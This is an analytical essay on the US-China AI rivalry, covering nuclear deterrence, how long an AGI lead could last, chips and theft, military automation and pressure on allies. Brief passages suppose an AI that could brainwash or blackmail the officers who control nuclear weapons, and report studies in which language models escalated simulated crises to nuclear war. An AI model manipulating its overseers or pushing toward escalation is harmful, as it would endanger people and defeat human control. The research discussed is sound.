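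In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect from a lead in advanced AI: military and cyber power that nobody could resist, protection even against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's political system. Protection against nuclear attack matters most between the United States and China, because each can destroy the other's cities. Missiles on submarines and trucks are safe mainly because enemies cannot find them. An AI that combined data from satellites, sonar and intercepted signals might find them all at once, and a missile shield might stop any that survived an attack. A country with both abilities could strike without fear of retaliation, or coerce its rival by threatening to strike.

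### Why nuclear retaliation is hard to escape

The political scientist James Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that nuclear weapons transformed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A small country can therefore deter a huge one. North Korea has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, but neither country could safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its own. Even if AGI made a country enormously rich, it could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear power.

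A country with AGI could escape nuclear deterrence only if it could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of those fired in return. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned the first time, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real opponent. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions that nobody could check beforehand.

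An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one launcher may still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each launcher.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, and Fearon cites the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who thinks that enough decoys might make it impossible for any computer to pick out the real targets. A general can choose an attack route by tossing coins in private, and even a very intelligent adversary could not predict the result because it would lack the necessary information. To resist hacking, armed forces can isolate their nuclear command networks from other computers, print random codes on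 paper, and load targets into missiles before launch.

A missile shield would face similar problems, since some weapons can change course unpredictably on their way to a target. Even if the shield worked, a country could deliver bombs by other means. Smugglers move large quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a state could not smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory and hide them there. A state could also place weapons on the seabed. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

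Fearon acknowledges that a scramble to restore the ability to retaliate would be expensive and dangerous. His argument also depends on the defender having enough time. A government can move its bombers or change its submarine patrols within days, but new submarines and torpedoes take years to build. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few months, only the quick measures would be available.

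Fearon does think AGI would have some military value. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could find every intruder in its own networks while blinding its enemy's command systems might gain a great deal in the short run. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have the most to fear. But Fearon expects AGI to favour defenders in most ground fighting, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire that AI has made more accurate.

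### Powers that nobody can imagine

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. Fearon asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They also suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm nuclear forces may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

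This is a good reason not to treat the chance of a decisive gain as zero, but it doesn't help estimate that chance. Fearon also points out that if AGI might do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The gorilla comparison is therefore a better argument for stopping than for racing, and Rendall and his co-authors do oppose a race. Fearon's case is weakest where it depends on people. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, though he doubts such an AI will exist.

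Mueller warns, in discussing preventive attacks, that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do. Chinese leaders might put other missiles on high alert if they wrongly believed that American AI could find their submarines, or fail to respond to a real threat if they wrongly believed the submarines were safe. Mueller adds that they might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company, and would then worry less about an American victory. Fearon's argument could therefore make a race less likely only if leaders accepted it.

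### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is one clear case of a revolutionary weapon that a single country possessed alone. The United States tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test. Espionage helped shorten the monopoly, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

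The atomic monopoly gave the United States little power over the Soviet Union. Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept West Berlin supplied. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch plan and went on building its own bomb.

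One reason was that the American arsenal was tiny. The country had about 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and around 50 in 1948, and teams of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people, but concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. Some public figures wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union while it had no bomb. The American government did neither, partly because it was unwilling to start such a war.

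The American nuclear monopoly did have benefits. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947 and still felt able to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, to defend western Europe. Fear of the bomb may also have made Stalin more careful. For example, he did not order his forces to shoot down planes in the Berlin airlift, though he may have had other reasons. The American advantage outlasted the monopoly because the Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach the United States until the mid-1950s.

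All this supports Fearon's view that a monopoly on a powerful technology does not guarantee dominance over other countries. If anything, an AI leader would face a harder problem, since China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1948. But a company can copy a trained AI in hours and set it to work on further research, whereas atomic bombs were slow to produce and did not help scientists invent better weapons. A four-year monopoly on AGI might therefore be worth much more than the four-year monopoly on the bomb was.

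### How far ahead the United States is

An American monopoly on AGI would probably last much less than four years if the present gap is any guide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier.

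The gap was about the same in the autumn. One commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on Epoch's index. An American model had first passed that score six months earlier, on April 23.

Other figures suggest that China has almost caught up. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But a percentage gap can shrink simply because the tests have become too easy, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test.

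| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

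On the easiest tests, American and Chinese models both score close to full marks. The gap is widest in building cyberattacks and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train for it. Kimi K3 showed the same pattern in July. It ranked third in the world on one general index (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

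Even a large difference in scores may represent only a few months of work, because the models are improving so quickly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability similar to that of an American model released four months earlier. Faster improvement also makes each month of lead more valuable. METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. In early 2025 it estimated that this length doubled about every seven months, so a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lead would allow tasks about 2.8 times as long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

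All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. The gap between the best models inside the laboratories may be larger or smaller.

### Chips, copying and theft

America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, experiments, and AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. China could concentrate its chips in a single project while American companies compete with one another. But if four American companies split the US total equally, each would still have more than twice as much computing power as all of China.

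So far, nine times the computing power has given the United States a lead of only about six months. Copying may be part of the reason, as Anthropic maintains. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models with research. An American company could make distillation much harder by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling it.

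Theft could end a lead more suddenly, because a trained model is a set of files, and a spy who stole them would give another country the whole model at once. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and a country with a ninth of the computing power could run only about a ninth as many copies. After 1945, Soviet scientists similarly had stolen designs for a bomb but still had to find uranium and build reactors. If AI comes to do most of the research, theft may let a follower match the leader's best model for a short time, but not the leader's pace of research.

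### Is the leader pulling away?

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. In a separate review of Anthropic's risk report (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

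*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further in the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses a simple extrapolation to suggest that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

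A leader that speeds up its AI research widens its lead only if the follower does not speed up too. If two countries are six months apart at the old pace of research and only the leader doubles its pace for a year, the gap grows to 18 months of old-pace progress. If both double their pace, the gap stays the same size and the follower can cover it in three months. Chinese laboratories can use their own models for research, as well as any American ones they can access. Evaluators measured similar gaps in June and October 2026, which suggests that Chinese laboratories were speeding up too, but a few months is too short a period to establish a trend.

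### From a better model to a stronger country

To gain from a better model, a country also has to use it to strengthen its economy or army. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, logistics and engineering talent also matter. Electricity is the standard example of how long this can take. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and did not supply more than half until around 1920. Owners first had to redesign their factories, which they had built around a central steam engine.

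The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine tools across its industries. Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity also changed armed forces broadly and slowly, and helped most where a strong civilian industry supported them. A country that invents a weapon can also lose its advantage in using it. Britain was the first country to use tanks, in 1916, but the German army used them far better in 1940.

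If AI follows this pattern, a country's advantage will depend more on how widely it adopts AI than on whether it reaches AGI first. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that China's policymakers are aiming for wide adoption rather than AGI. Ding has been sceptical that China can achieve this, and found in earlier work that the country was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. An American lead in the economic use of AI could therefore last longer than one in AI research.

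AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Companies can buy it over the internet without rebuilding anything, and the AI workers Parrack describes could do some of the reorganising themselves. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can remove the delay in adoption. An AI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, settle disputes between departments and train the troops. Mueller expects armed forces to need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely, which would give a rival six months behind time to respond.

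### Findings that would change the estimate

The United States would probably gain a good deal commercially and something militarily from reaching AGI first, but would still be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. The estimate of its gain should rise if the gap on private tests widens to a year or more while AI takes over more of the research, or if armed forces start to field AI-designed weapons within months instead of years. Navies would keep quiet about a breakthrough in finding submarines, but other countries might reveal it by suddenly moving their missiles or building new ways to deliver them.

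The estimate should fall if Chinese models come within a few weeks of American ones on tests that developers have not seen, or if the speed-up that METR measured stalls for lack of chips or experiments. The theft of a leading model would show how far a country can get with stolen software and few chips. If American companies kept their best models private for a year and Chinese laboratories then fell well behind, much of those laboratories' present strength must come from copying. In that case, the first country to reach AGI could keep its lead for longer than six months by hiding what it had built.

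## Whether military AI leaves leaders less time to choose in a crisis

Leaders can also lose options within hours or minutes if machines on both sides act faster than people can deliberate. Suppose American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan. AI helps each navy find the other's ships sooner and aim at them faster. One navy's commanders may lose ships if they insist on approving every shot and the enemy does not, so they let their defences fire automatically in some situations. The other navy sees or assumes this and does the same. Both precautions are sensible, but if a missile goes off by mistake, the two presidents may have minutes instead of hours to find out what happened, signal that they want to stop, and back down.

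In 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each might because the other might, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

The greater the advantage of striking first, the less sure a country needs to be that an attack is coming before it strikes. Suppose a country loses 60 units in a war if it strikes first, 100 if its enemy does, and nothing if there is peace. Striking first is then the better choice only if the country thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If faster targeting lets the first striker destroy more of the enemy's weapons, so that it loses only 30, the threshold falls to 30%. The enemy's threshold falls too, which gives both sides more reason to fear an attack. Speed has this effect only if it increases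 the advantage of striking first. A faster missile defence that keeps a fleet intact has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting safer for the fleet's owner.

Fast conventional fighting could also shorten the time for nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that governments afraid of losing a war before they can think might let local commanders use nuclear weapons without further orders. They might also plan to launch on warning, firing before incoming missiles land. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, gives an example from the nuclear scholar Stephen Herzog. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails, and an AI system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but it gives Chinese officers seconds instead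 of minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear.

Automated military systems might also escalate a conflict by reacting to one another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones share index down nearly 9% within minutes. The market recovered in less than an hour. Paul Scharre, who doubted that the AI competition was an arms race, uses the crash to warn of a "flash war". Nobody has the authority to halt a battle between two navies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too fast.

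The closest real case so far is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Keating says it was probably the first conflict in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-assisted weapons and AI-generated misinformation. False reports pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions, but the two countries agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

### What the two armed forces are building

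The American armed forces already use AI to find and choose targets. According to Keating (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*), their Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and has helped them pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukraine. American officials said that Maven and Anthropic's Claude were both widely used during the 2026 bombing of Iran. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. It is not clear whether AI helped select the school. Keating says the cause seems to have been outdated information listing the building as a military site. Faster targeting does not correct such errors, and it leaves people less time to notice them.

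The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 includes a project to use AI agents in managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon is also developing fleets of small, cheap drones that could create a "hellscape" for a Chinese force invading Taiwan.

China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as evolving towards "intelligentized" warfare, and in September 2025 the country displayed uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers in Xi'an had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report on China's armed forces that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three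 or four minutes. Such satellites give Chinese leaders more time to decide, but also make it possible for them to launch on a false warning.

Neither the United States nor China has banned weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define those levels. In 2018 China told the United Nations that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition required, among other conditions, that nobody be able to stop the weapon once it has started, so hardly any real weapon would qualify. The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep people in control of nuclear weapons does not cover conventional weapons.

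Militaries have delegated some decisions to machines for decades. Since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew might be too slow. The pressure to delegate is still greatest in missile defence. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's demand that the armed forces never use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Keating says a missile defence scenario was reportedly part of the dispute.

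### How people behave in crisis games

Researchers use wargames to study crisis decisions because they cannot stage a real crisis. In a wargame reported in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also adjusted how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, which is a reason to delegate besides the fear of being slow. A government can make its threat more convincing by giving up the ability to call off its own weapons, but it then loses the chance to back down.

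Players in a later game were much less willing to hand over control. In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a simulation at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which American policy specialists played China's top military commanders. They had to decide whether to turn on an AI system that could coordinate a whole fleet's defences and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire, and kept to this however dangerous the crisis became. The designers had scripted the system to malfunction anyway and kill American personnel, so the useful evidence is what the players did. But officers whose ships were sinking might choose differently from players in a conference room.

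*Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a 2023 experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS randomly split them into two groups, and only one group knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI. In the opening round, this knowledge made no statistically significant difference to how players responded. Over 60% of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves, and nobody relied on just one kind.

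The CSIS game is evidence against the idea that leaders make rash decisions because they fear a rival's AI, but with 29 players, only a very large difference would have shown up. CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how long they had to decide, so the game did not test whether having less time leaves leaders with fewer options.

Experts in another exercise, a game run by Hoover and the think tank CNAS, thought a country could reduce the danger by itself. Breaking Defense reports that they favoured new safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships, and thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them.

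### Language models as national leaders

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a well-known 2024 study in which five language models took part in simulated 14-day crises and chose from 27 possible actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation. Newer studies use stronger models and help explain when this happens.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Payne scored the actions on a scale hidden from the models, with concessions below zero, the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450, and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

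GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, its highest action was typically 175, a form of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, its highest action was typically 900, and it won six of eight games. No model made a concession in any game, even when losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

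These deadlines set the moment when a losing position would become final. They did not rush the models, which went through the same stages of reasoning on every turn. The result is therefore more relevant to leaders who think their chances are running out, like the German generals of 1914, than to leaders who have no time to think. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the result.

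The game also included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, without the opponent knowing. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing actions scored at 725 and 950, which were already so extreme that they left almost no room for error.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends more on the rules of a game than on the models playing it. In their game, AI players with a border dispute could set their own goals and describe any move they liked, and they repeatedly found ways out of the crisis. When the researchers ordered one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed several features of Payne's design, so they do not claim to know which change mattered. But if they are right,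 a government could make an AI adviser more dangerous just by giving it a goal that rules out compromise.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, examined the advice models give instead of how they play. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, and by at most about eight percentage points.

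The models' answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader with only five minutes to decide might not have time to repeat the question and notice the disagreement, and so might take a single answer for a settled judgement.

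This matters because officers already ask such models for advice. Keating mentions that the top American general in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions. But the simulations are weak evidence of how a government would behave. Presidents have advisers and allies, and they may be afraid for their own families. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their menus left out steps such as private signals or a request for more information. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* makes a similar criticism of abstract games between models. Running the same model a thousand times does not remove its biases. Human games are also distorted, because, as League and Dawson point out, players tend to act more readily than real leaders would.

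### How machines could give leaders more time

AI may also leave leaders with more options. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that if a machine recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have more time to decide what to do. Better surveillance could also show that a rival's troop movements are only an exercise. CSIS adds that because wars are rare, a system trained on past events would tend to treat unusual activity as routine. Such a system would prevent some false alarms but might also miss a real surprise attack.

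Uncrewed weapons can make milder responses possible. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an uncrewed drone. Calling it off would have been much harder for him if American pilots had died. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in wargames with national security professionals. Those told that an enemy had shot down a drone responded with more restraint than those told it had shot down a crewed aircraft.

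If shooting down a drone is unlikely to start a war, rivals may do it more often, and governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Players in RAND's wargame thought crewed systems might deter an attack better, presumably because a country that risks its own people looks more committed.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Petrov later explained that he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles,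 and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack.

A modern AI system might have recognised the reflections, or compared the satellite images with radar data and dismissed the alarm within seconds. But the error came from an unusual alignment of sun, clouds and satellites, which training data often lacks. Engineers would also have to rely on simulations of a nuclear attack, because there are no recordings of a real one. Petrov drew on knowledge from outside the warning system about what a sensible attacker would do.

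He might also have been less likely to doubt better technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed problems that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other reliable instruments contradicted it.

This is a particular problem for nuclear warning. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites see 100,000 suspicious flashes for every real attack, and a system mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a missile. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. A system ten times as accurate will raise about ten, so roughly nine in ten alarms will still be false. But officers who hear alarms far less often may be much more inclined to believe them.

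It is uncertain how much Petrov's decision mattered, because he did not control any missiles and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. Still, the case suggests that the effect of AI depends on the job people give it. A system that checks other sensors' alarms gives a leader grounds to wait, while one whose own alarm triggers a response leaves the leader no chance to question it.

### Which governments can afford to wait

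Governments that fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike will probably give machines more control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less reason it has to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may therefore be more tempted than the United States to accept such a system.

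Automation can reduce the fear of a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. This was frightening, but a Soviet leader who trusted the system had less reason to act on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if he waited and was killed.

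China's leaders face a similar choice as American sensors improve. If they believe their submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack, they can take time to investigate a satellite warning. But if they thought American AI could find their submarines, they might put other missiles on high alert, as Mueller warned, and leave themselves less time to recognise a false alarm.

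## What the rivalry does to allies and to states in between

In a war over Taiwan, American forces would probably use their bases in Japan, so Japan could be attacked even if its government wanted to stay out. American allies have to weigh both this danger and the risk that the United States might not help them when they need it, long before any crisis.

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described how an ally fears both abandonment, in which its protector leaves it to face danger alone, and entrapment, in which the protector drags it into a conflict. Reducing one fear usually increases the other. An ally that supports its protector loyally is less likely to be abandoned but shares more of its protector's quarrels. It may stay out of them by continuing to trade with the protector's enemy, but then it looks less worth defending.

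As a rivalry intensifies, a protector can demand more of its allies. Suppose an ally would earn 10 units by selling technology to the rival, but refusing its protector's request to stop would raise the chance of abandonment by 5 percentage points. If the ally would lose 100 units from abandonment, refusing adds an expected loss of 5, so it keeps selling. If the rival becomes more threatening and the ally would lose 300, the expected loss rises to 15 and the ally stops selling, even though the protector has made no new threat. But a protector facing a dangerous rival also needs its allies more. If that need reduced the added risk of abandonment to 2 percentage points, the expected loss would be only 6 and the ally could keep selling.

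Snyder thought allies have more freedom when there are only two great powers. During the Cold War the United States had its own reasons to defend western Europe, so European governments could quarrel with it without much fear of losing its protection. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

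Washington can now punish an ally without abandoning it, by withholding chips while keeping American troops in place. An ally is more likely to believe that threat than a threat to end the alliance. American allies may therefore have less freedom than they might expect with two leading AI powers.

### What each power can withhold

AI depends on several things that most countries cannot make for themselves.

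| What other states need | Who controls it | How a government can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | American designers and Taiwanese factories | Washington can refuse licences, cap the number of chips or set conditions on their use. |
| Chip-making machines | Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Their governments can stop sales, spare parts and repairs. |
| Cloud computing | Mainly American companies | Sanctions can oblige a company to cut off a customer. |
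| AI models | American companies for the best closed models, Chinese companies for the best open-weight ones | A company can withdraw access to a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded. |
| Rare earths and other critical minerals | China, which refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths | Beijing can delay or refuse export licences. |

Washington can also restrict goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, American export law applies to a foreign product if American technology or software went into making it. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to more chip-making equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar controls of their own. An ally could not easily avoid restrictions, because if it did not write its own, the United States could impose American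 ones on its companies.

American rules on AI chip exports keep changing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls this the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had by then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. A country that builds its economy around American chips therefore depends on political events in Washington that may have nothing to do with it.

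### The Netherlands and the machines China wants

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019. Soon afterwards the Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML has never delivered such a machine to China. The Dutch government clearly had the option of allowing the sale, and pressure from the rivalry helped to remove it.

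In October 2022 the United States restricted American companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China. The restrictions would have achieved much less if Dutch and Japanese companies had taken over the orders, so Washington needed both governments to cooperate. That gave them some bargaining power, since neither wanted its companies to give up sales that the other's might gain. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines.

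The Dutch lost less from the export controls than this sequence suggests. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about a seventh in 2022 to more than a third in 2024, as Chinese companies bought machines that the rules did not cover, partly for fear of further restrictions. The Dutch government also had its own reasons for the controls. Its intelligence services regarded Chinese espionage as a serious threat to the country's technology companies, and ministers did not want Dutch machines to help China make better weapons. They might have accepted some controls without American pressure, though probably later and on fewer machines.

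A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia did more immediate harm. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands but belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist. In September 2025 the United States extended the blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. Dutch court records show that American officials had warned the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of the company's major decisions. The Dutch economics minister said he had acted because of bad management at Nexperia, and denied that American pressure was the reason.

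China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, where the company packaged most of its chips. These were cheap, simple parts with little connection to AI, but carmakers in several countries soon ran short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November after China began allowing shipments again. Before the dispute, the Netherlands could host a Chinese-owned chipmaker and stay on good terms with both powers, but by October either could penalise it for how it treated the company. This is close to Snyder's entrapment, although it involved trade instead of war.

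The Netherlands can still act with other countries on AI safety. On 10 November 2026, its foreign ministry published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration's supporters describe the risks of the most advanced models as global and say that no single state or company can manage them.

### Pax Silica

Since December 2025 the State Department has been organising a much wider coalition called Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace". It covers the whole supply chain for AI, from mines to data centres. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, wants to make American-led systems "the global default", as he put it at an event held by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

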